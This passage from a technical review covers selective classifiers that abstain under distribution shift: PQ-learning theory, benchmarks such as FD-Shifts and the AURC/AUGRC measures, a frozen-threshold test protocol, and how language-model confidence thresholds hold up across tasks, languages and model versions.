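A refined version of the bound penalizes abstention only on inputs that become more than $k$ times as common, but it multiplies the last term by $k$. At the clinic where the share of dense breasts doubles from 34% to 68%, the total variation distance is 0.34, but no scan becomes more than twice as common, so the bound with $k = 2$ has no abstention penalty.

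### How hard the computation is

Rejectron and the fixed-cost method for classification both require a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any data set. Finding that rule is NP-hard for many simple classes of rules, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that a weaker procedure, which only has to cope with noise in one of the two classes, is enough. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the inputs that $f$ labels positive from those it labels negative. Within each part, it trains classifiers to recognise target inputs that clearly don't come from the source, and rejects those inputs.

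The slicing is necessary because, without it, $C$ may contain no boundary that separates the new points from the old ones. Suppose $C$ contains all straight boundaries through the centre of a circle, the source consists of two opposite points on the circle, and the target adds another opposite pair. Every such boundary puts opposite points on different sides, so none can separate the new pair from the old pair. But the half that $f$ labels positive contains only one old point and one new point, which a boundary can separate.

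Kalai and Kanade also prove that no weaker procedure would suffice, because any PQ learner could be turned into one that handles such one-sided noise. PQ learning is therefore hard even for conjunctions, which are rules such as "fever and cough and no rash". An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would yield an efficient ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or", and researchers have sought such a learner since 1984. Parity rules depend on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. They are PQ-learnable, although no one knows an efficient way to learn them from noisy labels.

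A learner might have an easier task if it could reject a whole data set instead of judging each input. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a model in which the learner either returns a classifier with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the target or rejects the target. The learner must accept if the source and target inputs have the same distribution. One method in the paper compares the averages of the features, and of products of several features, in the two samples. If these match closely, a polynomial fitted to the training data is also accurate on the target.

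This method is efficient for several basic classes, including linear boundaries, if the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. But rejecting every input also discards correct answers. In the cut-off example, no classifier that always answers can guarantee fewer than 20% errors, so a learner with a 5% limit has to reject all 1,000 inputs, including the 600 easy ones. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the earlier tests can reject a target even when the total variation distance is far below $\varepsilon$. Their version tolerates a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. They also gave the first efficient PQ learners for several classes, again for Gaussian or similarly regular training data.

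Without such an assumption about the training data, rejecting whole data sets is no easier than abstaining on individual inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any learner that rejects whole targets into a PQ learner. When the learner rejects a target, it has detected some difference between the two samples. The method uses that difference to divide the inputs into regions and runs the learner again on each one, until every region either passes the learner's test or contains almost only source inputs or almost only target inputs. It abstains on the regions dominated by the target. The hardness of PQ learning therefore also applies to learners that reject whole targets, even for linear boundaries. If the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target,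 linear boundaries become efficiently PQ-learnable for any training distribution.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster PQ learning algorithm for several classes, including DNF formulas with uniformly distributed training inputs. The algorithm looks for a polynomial that is much larger on the accepted target inputs than on the training inputs, rejects the inputs that make it large, and repeats. It still requires the training distribution to be regular, which has not been proved for photographs or medical scans.

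### Policies that learn when to stop

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, May 2026) extended Rejectron from single predictions to sequences of actions. The learner receives an expert's states and actions from a training environment, such as a car's camera images and steering commands, but only states from the test environment, such as dashcam footage from another city. It must learn a policy that rarely stops in the training environment and, in the test environment, performs almost as well as the expert until it stops.

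Running Rejectron separately at every step would work, but the amount of data required by the resulting bound grows with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron instead follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and compares it with a small set of other policies that also fit them, called "validators". It stops as soon as one validator would act differently.

A few validators are enough because policies drawn at random in the same way are all equally likely to be the first to depart from the learner's choice. With 19 validators and one further policy drawn this way, the further policy has at most a 5% chance of departing first. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to choose validators so that a similar limit holds for every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the journey.

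For experts who always act the same way in the same state, the bound shrinks at about the same rate as Rejectron's. Experts who vary their actions are harder to imitate, and the number of demonstrations must grow at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^3$, even for a single step.

Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander, with 30 demonstrations in still air and 30 unlabelled flights in wind. At a suitable threshold, the policy rarely handed control to the expert in still air but often did in wind. The test used three validators chosen by a heuristic search, so the theorems don't apply to it.

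### What deep networks do not supply

The guarantees require the class $C$ to contain the correct rule. Suppose the correct label in the cut-off example turns negative again above 0.9, where the source has no examples. Every cut-off in the 0.3–0.4 range labels inputs above 0.9 positive, so Rejectron finds no disagreement and answers all of them wrongly.

A more flexible class would protect against this, but deep networks are too flexible. A large enough network can fit almost any labelling of the training and target inputs together. Some network in the class therefore matches $f$ on every training example and differs from it on every new input, so an exact Rejectron would abstain on the entire target sample, even if that sample came from the source. The bound is also uninformative for very flexible classes. With a VC dimension of one million, $\varepsilon^*$ falls below 1 only when each sample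 has more than about 157 million examples. Ordinary training evidently produces some networks more readily than others, since it works when the training and target data match, but no theory describes this tendency precisely enough to define a useful $C$.

The labels also have to be almost free of noise. If the best rule in $C$ gets a fraction $\eta$ of both source and target labels wrong, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that the rates of source abstentions and wrong target answers are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% when $\eta$ is 2%. The best known efficient guarantees are much looser. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of each distribution and the classifier may abstain on 10% of source inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' bound allows wrong answers on slightly more than 21% of the target.

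Rejectron can safely stop only when no rule in $C$ disagrees with $f$ on more than $\varepsilon$ of the target sample. A designer can try to train a second network that agrees with the first on the training data and disagrees on the target, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. A poor search therefore makes the system answer too often, and nobody can see the errors without target labels. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm with a guarantee for networks, but the algorithm rejects whole data sets, handles only one hidden layer and requires a regular training distribution.

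Simpler versions of the idea can still be useful. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents a statistical test for harmful shifts, with Rejectron as its main motivation. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simpler variant on handwritten letters. They trained one model to classify eight lowercase letters and another to distinguish training inputs from target inputs, and abstained on letters that looked like target inputs.

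In one test, half of the target letters were capitals. In another, half were near-identical copies of a few letters that the classifier had got wrong. With a suitable threshold, the variant kept both source abstentions and target errors low. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from source data alone when to abstain, did well on the capitals, with an error rate of 0.8%. On the copied mistakes, its reported error rate was 77%. That is too high for a mixture in which half the letters were ordinary, so the figure may cover only the copies. SelectiveNet could not detect the repetition because it processed each letter without using the rest of the target sample.

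## How selective classifiers are tested, and what the tests miss

Most published tests of selective classifiers either include no data distributed differently from the training data or do not fix a threshold in advance, so they would not show that an old threshold no longer suits changed inputs.

Jaeger and colleagues reviewed how researchers test confidence scores and found that work on selective classification, misclassification detection and uncertainty estimation used i.i.d. test sets almost exclusively. The exceptions they list are a study of uncertainty estimates on corrupted images, a comparison of classifiers on unfamiliar subclasses, and Kamath and colleagues' work on question answering. Research on out-of-distribution detection did test on changed data, but the only change was the addition of new classes.

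### Three pitfalls

Jaeger and colleagues describe three pitfalls in these tests. One is that each field has its own measure, and some measures reward the wrong thing. Papers on misclassification detection mostly report the AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. But many methods change the classifier as well as the score, so each method's AUROC is based on a different set of errors. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong and its score has an AUROC of 0.8. A new training method adds 100 errors, all with lower scores than any right answer. The AUROC rises to 0.9, although the classifier makes twice as many mistakes.

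ConfidNet, an additional network that predicts a classifier's confidence, had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a lower, and so better, AURC on both datasets (0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100). Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended AURC instead of AUROC.

Another pitfall is that tests cover a narrow range of changes in the data. Researchers had built many realistic tests of whether classifiers stay accurate under covariate shift, but no comparable tests of whether confidence scores catch the remaining errors. The last pitfall is that tests of out-of-distribution detection measure whether a score flags outliers, not errors. Under covariate shift, it is also unclear what counts as an outlier. For example, there is no clear point at which a blurred photograph becomes one.

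### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-Shifts, runs the same tests on scores from all these fields. It uses six source data sets: Camelyon17, iWildCam, BREEDS, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The changes between training and test data include a new hospital, new camera locations, unfamiliar kinds of object within a known category, and corrupted images. To test new classes, the benchmark adds images from other collections or holds back 40% of the classes during training.

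Most tests use a fairly small convolutional network, such as a ResNet-50 for the first three data sets. The others use a vision transformer, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. Besides softmax, the scores include the maximum logit, ConfidNet, several scores based on dropout, and DeepGamblers, which trains the network with an extra output for abstaining.

The table shows the AURC of the softmax score, multiplied by 1,000.

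| Change | Small network, matching data | Small network, changed data | Transformer, matching data | Transformer, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 10.1 | 143 | 0.09 | 62.5 |
| BREEDS, unfamiliar kinds | 8.19 | 175 | 1.89 | 105 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 62.3 | 69.5 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 5.62 | 93.0 | 0.95 | 9.77 |

On Camelyon17, the small network's selective risk, averaged over all coverage levels, rises from 1% to 14%. Rabanser and Papernot also found a growing gap to a perfect ordering on this data set. New camera locations barely affect the small network, and the transformer even does better on them. The transformer's BREEDS result may be too favourable, because BREEDS consists of ImageNet photographs and the network had probably already seen the kinds the test treats as unfamiliar.

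None of the published methods beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of shifts. Softmax, either alone or averaged over 50 dropout runs, was best or close to best on all the test data that matched the training data and on every shift except new classes. Other methods did well in some tests. ConfidNet, for example, beat softmax at the new hospital, with an AURC of 132 against 143, but did worse with the new cameras, with 144 against 69.5.

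This result counts against the newer methods but doesn't show that softmax is safe. The baseline also covers two scores, and the one that does better on source data can do much worse on shifted data. With the transformer on Camelyon17, dropout improved the AURC on matching data from 0.09 to 0.05 but worsened it at the new hospital from 62.5 to 304.

Rounding probably put softmax at a disadvantage in some earlier comparisons. With 32-bit numbers, many very confident outputs round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. Such errors affected 82% of the transformer's outputs on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit numbers lowered its AURC from 3.48 to 0.95, a larger improvement than many new methods offer.

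### The best score depends on the test data

The next table compares four scores on the small network, again by AURC times 1,000. The last two columns show results on CIFAR-100 with images from new classes added.

| Score | Camelyon17, matching | Camelyon17, new hospital | CIFAR-100, matching | With TinyImageNet | With house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 10.1 | 143 | 70.2 | 321 | 533 |
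| Maximum logit | 10.1 | 143 | 87.6 | 270 | 544 |
| ConfidNet | 5.04 | 132 | 72.7 | 285 | 552 |
| DeepGamblers | 4.08 | 218 | 89.8 | 291 | 520 |

Of the four methods, DeepGamblers performs best on Camelyon17 data that match the training data and worst on data from the new hospital. On CIFAR-100, softmax scores 70.2 and maximum logit scores 87.6, where lower is better. When the test adds TinyImageNet photographs, maximum logit does better, with 270 against 321 for softmax. When the test adds images of house numbers instead, softmax does slightly better.

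When Jaeger and colleagues tested how well each score rejects new classes, they removed the CIFAR-100 images that the classifier had got wrong, so that these errors would not obscure the result. An operator can't remove such errors, and softmax catches them better than maximum logit does. The figures therefore make maximum logit look better against softmax than it would in deployment.

Liang and colleagues keep the ordinary errors in their mixtures, but the sizes of the image collections determine the proportions. A hospital where 2% of inputs are unfamiliar might need a different score from the one that ranks first in those tests.

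### AUGRC, a second way to average

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. Selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of answers, so a very confident error raises the risk most when there are few answers, and it still adds to the risk at every later point on the curve. The co-authors included Jaeger and Lüth, who had recommended AURC a year earlier.

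Their alternative averages the share of all inputs that the classifier answers wrongly. They call this share the "generalised risk", and the area under its curve the AUGRC. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 P(\text{answered and wrong at coverage } c)\,dc = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

For the ten scans in the introductory example, $a = 0.7$. The wrong answer ranks higher in seven of the 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 2/3 and the AUGRC is 0.115. If the confident mistake at rank 4 swaps places with the right answer at rank 1, the AURC rises from 0.164 to 0.297, while the AUGRC rises only to 0.145.

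AUGRC is half the probability that, given two inputs drawn at random, the classifier gets both wrong, or gets one wrong and ranks it above the other. (Traub and colleagues leave out the half.) Better accuracy or a better AUROC therefore always improves AUGRC if the other stays the same, which isn't true of AURC. On CIFAR-10, a dropout score had a better AURC than DeepGamblers, despite the higher accuracy and better ranking of DeepGamblers. A few high-confidence errors among its 446 caused this, and many of the images behind such errors had ambiguous or wrong labels.

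Using AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of the six data sets, even without a shift, but it did not change the overall picture. For softmax on Camelyon17, AUGRC times 1,000 rose from 8.13 to 91.3 at the new hospital. The formula implies that the network's error rate there was between 18% and 43%, unless the score ranked errors worse than chance. The error rate on matching data was about 6%, so it at least tripled at the new hospital, however well the score ranked the errors within that range.

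Because AUGRC counts pairs, the published figures also allow a rough estimate of when maximum logit becomes the better choice on CIFAR-100. If the test combined 10,000 images from CIFAR-100 with 10,000 from TinyImageNet, the two scores would tie when new classes made up about 30% of the inputs. Energy began to outperform softmax at a similar share in Xia and Bouganis's tests.

AUGRC has a drawback for a clinic that wants only the safest answers. At 1% coverage, the generalised risk can't exceed 1% even if every answer is wrong, so failures among the most confident answers hardly affect the total. Traub and colleagues recommend AUGRC for comparing methods and selective risk for judging a particular application. They also suggest measuring the area over only the coverage levels that matter.

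### What both areas leave out

Neither area tests a threshold fixed in advance. To calculate the risk at 60% coverage, a researcher sorts the test inputs by score and accepts the top 60%, so the threshold depends on the scores of the inputs being tested. But a deployed system has to decide whether to accept an input before all the inputs have arrived.

The AURC and the AUGRC would therefore stay the same in the earlier example, where every scan's score rose by the same amount, even though selective risk at the old threshold more than tripled.

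Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their evaluation, like most existing work, covers only the "potential" of each score. They leave the choice of calibration set and threshold to future work. They also chose some settings for their results. For example, their nearest-neighbour score was very sensitive to the number of neighbours, and they used two because that worked best. Jaeger and colleagues did freeze thresholds in their SGR test, which is separate from the main FD-Shifts comparison.

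*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) shows that two systems with the same AURC can perform very differently depending on how their thresholds are set. Both systems used the same score for a language model's decisions, so both had an AURC of 0.0948 on shifted data. One rule chose a single threshold using source data pooled with stand-ins for shifted data. The other could send an input to a separate threshold for shifted data. With a 5% risk target, the pooled rule answered 50.1% of inputs but exceeded the target in 6 of 27 tests, while the other rule never exceeded it but answered only 1.4%. With a 10% target, the pooled rule exceeded the target in three tests and the other rule in six.

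A fixed threshold can also limit risk better than expected when the data change. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested the same model with 18 frames of each video and with six. At one fixed threshold, coverage fell from 87.7% to 78.7%, while risk barely changed, from 17.9% to 18.2%. But with only about 300 questions, each risk figure has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate increase.

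### Thresholds fixed in advance on 44 data sets

In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), Pugnana, Perini and colleagues compared 18 methods on 20 image data sets and 24 tabular data sets, such as financial records. They set each threshold on a separate calibration set and measured coverage and risk on test data. In most of the tests, the calibration and test data were random splits of the same data set, so they had the same distribution.

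Averaging the softmax outputs of ten networks gave the lowest error rates, but at every coverage level at least nine other methods were not significantly worse. Realised coverage was usually close to its target. Since the splits were random, this mainly confirms that setting a threshold on a calibration set works when the calibration and test data come from the same distribution.

On seven data sets with two classes, most methods answered disproportionately few inputs from the rarer class, which made up at most a quarter of the examples. At a target coverage of 70%, its share of the answered inputs was less than half its overall share for 11 of the 18 methods. For SelectiveNet, it was 37.5% of the overall share. At that ratio, if 10% of a hospital's patients had a disease, they would make up less than 4% of those who got an answer. Only two methods, both designed to preserve the ranking of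 rare and common classes, avoided this drop.

Pugnana and colleagues also used SGR to meet error targets. The strictest target was one-tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common class. The ensemble's error rate averaged about a third of that target. With REG, a method that trains a second model to predict errors, the error rate averaged nearly three times the target, even though the test data matched the training data and SGR was allowed only a 0.1% chance of failure. One likely reason is that SGR returns a threshold even when none can meet the target.

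One test of changed data gave the image classifiers pictures made of random pixels and kept the old thresholds for abstaining. The classifiers should answer none of these pictures, so the right coverage is zero. An ensemble that abstained when its networks' combined output was too uncertain came closest, but it still answered 22% of them on average. The method that averaged softmax scores, which did best on data matching the training data, answered 35%. For one collection of tissue images, most methods answered nearly all the random pictures, while REG, one of the weakest methods on matching data, rejected them all.

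This test uses a frozen threshold, but random pixels look nothing like the scans a hospital would receive. A classifier could learn to reject them and still accept a blurred scan or one showing an unfamiliar disease.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks confirm that the best score depends on both the network and how the data change. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sorted new image collections into near, middle and far groups by their similarity to the training data. Simple probability scores caught ordinary errors best for every type of network. On convolutional networks, margins did best on near collections, while scores based on the geometry of the features did about as well on more distant ones. On transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how poorly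 the usual patterns in the training features could reconstruct a new input.

They also predicted a shortlist of good scores from measurements of the trained network, without using any changed data. On a network type that the predictor had not seen, the shortlist's average shortfall from the best available score was 55–80% smaller than that of always using one fixed score. But the calculation uses the best score on each shortlist, which an operator can't identify without labels. This gives a longer list an advantage over a single score, so the benefit in practice would be smaller.

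*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how much accuracy on satellite images improves when a model abstains on the 10% of inputs it is least confident about. The gain shrank to zero as the shift from the training data became more severe. For the most overconfident models, abstaining made the remaining answers slightly less accurate.

An average over all answers can also hide where a score fails. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tested software that marks shadows in aerial images of cities that were not in its training data. For background pixels, the AURC was only 0.006 worse than for software trained on the same city. Most of the decline in performance was on shadow pixels.

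Choosing the best score for a new site can require many labels. Suppose two scores use the same classifier, but the first accepts image A before image B and the second does the reverse. Accuracy is the same for both, so which score is better depends on which image the classifier got wrong. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, calculated how many labels would settle such comparisons by AUGRC, regardless of the remaining labels. For pretrained image classifiers, identifying the exact winner took 68–91% of 10,000 labels. Allowing a difference of 0.0005 in AUGRC reduced this to 50–67%.

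That standard is stricter than most operators need, because it requires certainty about one particular set of images. A random sample with far fewer labels could show that one score is probably better. Still, measuring the error rate at a threshold already in use is a much smaller task than finding the best of several scores.

### A protocol with a frozen threshold

A test that resembles deployment could work as follows:

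1. Choose the classifier, the score, all its settings and the threshold on source data, then freeze them.
2. Collect labelled inputs for each expected change, along with fresh inputs from the source, and record any groups that matter.
3. For each change and group, count the inputs, the answers and the wrong answers, and report coverage and selective risk.
4. Combine the counts to show the results at several mixing shares.
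5. Only then choose a new threshold using the changed data, and report what it could have achieved.

The table shows a made-up report for mammography software with a target risk of 2%. The last column gives the highest selective risk compatible with the counts at 95% confidence.

| Test data | Inputs | Answers | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scanner, all | 2,000 | 1,600 | 32 | 80% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
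| Usual scanner, dense breasts | 680 | 440 | 18 | 65% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Usual scanner, other breasts | 1,320 | 1,160 | 14 | 88% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| New scanner | 2,000 | 1,200 | 96 | 60% | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The overall risk meets the target, but the risk for women with dense breasts is twice as high. The upper limits show how much of each result could be due to chance, which matters most for small groups.

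With a frozen threshold, the software's handling of each scan doesn't depend on the other scans, so the mixture formula applies directly. If 10% of scans come from the new scanner, coverage is 78% and risk is 2.5%. If half do, coverage is 70% and risk is 4.6%. If instead 5% of the inputs are misfiled chest X-rays, coverage is 77% and risk is 3.3%. AURC figures can't be combined this way, because the AURC of a mixture also depends on how scans from one source rank against those from another.

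The last step helps identify what went wrong. If a new threshold would lower risk on the new scanner to 2% at 55% coverage, the old threshold was the main problem, and a modest set of new labels could fix it. If 2% risk is possible only at 5% coverage, the classifier or its score has to change.

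## Language models, whose training distribution is unknown

A test with a frozen threshold requires telling source data from changed data, which is easy if a model has learned its task from one published collection. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) used such a model in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, the first study of the problem in language processing. They trained BERT, an early and fairly small language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a phrase from the passage. They then tested it on 4,000 new SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other collections, such as questions about news articles or trivia.

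The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and between 18% and 48% of the others, depending on the collection. On average, it got about 60% of the mixture right. With a perfect ranking, the system could therefore answer 75% of the questions at 80% accuracy, but with the softmax score it could answer only 48% at that accuracy.

Softmax fell short because the same score corresponded to different accuracy in the two halves of the test. At a score of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones, but any threshold accepts or rejects both at that score. When all the test questions came from one collection, softmax ranked them about as well as the best alternative.

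That alternative was a "calibrator", a second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third collection that was not used in the test. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56%. A calibrator trained on SQuAD questions alone reached 54%, so most of the gain came from using a calibrator rather than from adding the third collection.

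The third collection helped because SQuAD questions provide no examples of how the model behaves on unfamiliar passages. Passage length was a useful clue because it differs a lot between collections, and without it coverage fell to 52%. The gain was largest when the third collection resembled the unfamiliar test questions. For example, TriviaQA and SearchQA both use web snippets, and each helped when the other supplied the test questions. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

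These coverage figures are the best possible for each score, because the researchers set the thresholds using the test answers. They also inspected 100 confident answers marked wrong on TriviaQA and found that 62 were acceptable but differed from the official wording.

### The assumption moves to the calibration set

Nobody outside the developer can repeat this experiment on a typical large language model. Such models learn from much of the public web, and few developers publish a full list of their training data, so an outsider can't divide questions into familiar and unfamiliar ones. The threshold depends on whether the prompts in the calibration set resemble those that users will send, not on that division.

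If the calibration questions come from a public benchmark, the model may have seen them, with their answers, in its unknown training data. The threshold would then probably be too low. Fresh questions from actual users are safer, but someone has to label them.

One alternative is to reweight old calibration prompts, but density ratios are hard to estimate for text. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings, and use a classifier to estimate the weights from the embeddings. A heavily weighted new prompt could get a prediction set containing every possible answer, so they replace its weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, their sets contained the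 right answer more reliably than unweighted ones. However, the weights can only correct for differences that the embedding captures. If an easy and a hard question on the same subject have similar embeddings, a shift towards hard questions may go uncorrected.

Many recent tests split one benchmark at random into calibration and test sets, so they don't measure how well a method works when the data change. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses half of its data to set a threshold for stopping a model partway through its reasoning. On the other half, the abstention rate was on average within 1.2 percentage points of the target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also draws its calibration and test questions from the same pool.

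### Moving a threshold to another task

Salem and colleagues chose a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and used it on ARC Challenge, whose multiple-choice science questions are easier. Their target was at most 10% errors. The table shows coverage on ARC for different numbers of labelled ARC questions.

| Calibration data | None | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
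| MMLU-Pro only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro, reweighted | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| ARC only | 0% | 0% | 28% | 56% | 70% |
| Both, pooled | 29% | 33% | 34% | 36% | 42% |

The old threshold was too strict, so it rejected answers that could have been given while still meeting the target. With 25 labeled ARC questions, no threshold can be shown to meet the target, because even 25 right answers leave an upper bound of 11% on the error rate. With 100 or more, using the new labels alone works better than pooling them with the old ones. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B get more than half of MMLU-Pro wrong. No threshold met the target there, so neither model answered any ARC questions without new labels.

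Calibrating on easy questions and testing on hard ones is more dangerous. When Salem and colleagues did this with Qwen, using another model's confidence to define difficulty, 23% of its answers were wrong. Some changes are harmless, though. Rewording the prompt in a formal academic style left the error rate at 7.8%, well within the target, whereas the request for step-by-step reasoning described earlier had raised it to 20%.

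The format of a question can also affect calibration. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tests a commercial "decision model", which returns a probability for each option on a fixed list. Jev's probabilities were well calibrated when it had to choose one option. When it classified separately whether each of 28 emotions applied to a text, it answered yes too often, and the best cut-offs for a yes had a median of 0.86 instead of the usual 0.5.

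A confidence score's ranking of answers may carry over to new data better than a threshold set on that score. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains models to produce a better confidence signal. Across three models, four question sets and two measures, this signal ranked answers better than the competing methods did in 22 of 24 comparisons, including most of those on question sets outside the training distribution. But both measures average over thresholds, so the result doesn't show that a threshold chosen on one question set would work on another.

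Calibration can also deteriorate when the data change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method for calibrating confidence without ground-truth labels. When the language of the maths problems changed, the method still lowered the average calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08. But when the data changed from one maths collection to another, one variant that had done well on matching data did worse than the model's raw token probabilities.

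### One threshold in 51 languages

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 requests to a digital assistant, each in 51 languages. The system answered if the model's top probability was at least 0.9. OpenAI's model, gpt-6-luna, correctly identified a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have received an automatic answer.

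All three models answered a smaller share of requests in each of the 50 other languages than in English. The OpenAI model, for example, answered 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. Lower accuracy explains some of this, but even among requests that a model got right in both languages, it answered the English version 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average. The error rate among the answers was at most 8.2% in every language, so the change of language mainly reduced how many requests were answered.

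The OpenAI model's selective risk was higher on a different task, judging how one sentence relates to another, where it reached 29% in Urdu.

Yao and colleagues also gave each language its own threshold, fitted to a 5% error rate on half of the requests. On the other half, English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages, so unequal thresholds did not fully explain the gap. Machine-translating the requests into English before classifying them nearly removed the gap at the 0.9 threshold, but English coverage remained higher at the 5% error target.

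The separate thresholds gave error rates above 5% on the other half about half the time, even though both halves came from the same data. A threshold that only just meets a target on the calibration set leaves no margin for random variation. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a similar rule: it takes the lowest threshold that gives 75% accuracy on validation questions.

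### A new version of the model

Even if users keep sending the same prompts, a threshold can fail because the developer has changed the model. This is a form of conditional shift, so reweighting the old calibration data can't correct it.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned language models on one task after another and kept the old conformal thresholds. The prediction sets should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. For Llama-3 8B, this share, called coverage, fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks in the worst case, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting level. On average, coverage fell about 3.4 times as much as accuracy. An operator who checked only accuracy after each update would have missed most of the drop in coverage.

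The sets deteriorated because the probabilities behind the predictions changed. In one model, the change in the score distribution explained 89% of the variation in how far the sets deteriorated, while the change in accuracy explained 18%. Refitting the threshold for each task on 200 held-out examples reduced the average shortfall in one difficult sequence from 33 points to about 2. A single threshold fitted on all the tasks together left a shortfall of nearly 6 points.

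A new version can also change the order of the scores or make them useless. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied models that grade the quality of research proposals. These grades are not confidence scores, but people apply fixed thresholds to them in the same way. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, the grades became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, which a new threshold can largely correct. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59% of the top-ranked group changed, and 93% of the proposals received the same grade, so no threshold could separate them. Zhang and Yang propose scoring about 200 reference examples before each switch to decide whether to set a new threshold, regrade everything or replace the new model.

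Updating a language model can raise its average accuracy but still introduce errors on individual questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an old model had answered correctly and its successor got wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The new model's own confidence was the best predictor of these errors on multiple-choice questions and simple maths. On harder maths and code, adding a measure of how much the update had changed the model's probabilities often helped. The evidence on code is limited, because one of the two code benchmarks had only 10 to 17 such errors per update.

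### Confidence when most of a video is missing

An input can also lose information that the model needs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (January 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model's average stated confidence was 0.832 with 15 to 18 frames per video and 0.804 with six. A second measure of confidence, the probability of the chosen answer letter, rose from 0.870 to 0.876 with fewer frames. The paper concludes that confidence doesn't track the available evidence.

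That conclusion is too strong for the six-frame test. Confidence should follow the chance of a right answer, not the number of frames, and the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. At a fixed threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% and selective risk stayed at about 9%, which is how a selective classifier should respond. The paper's main example of overconfidence is a wrong answer about two dogs with a confidence of 0.70, so the system would have abstained at the 0.71 threshold.

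Another test in the same paper supports the claim better. When the model was given frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the chosen letter fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from about 5 points to about 9, and it was also close to 9 when the model was given only the second half. The test used 300 questions, so chance may explain part of the increase.

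### New thresholds after each change

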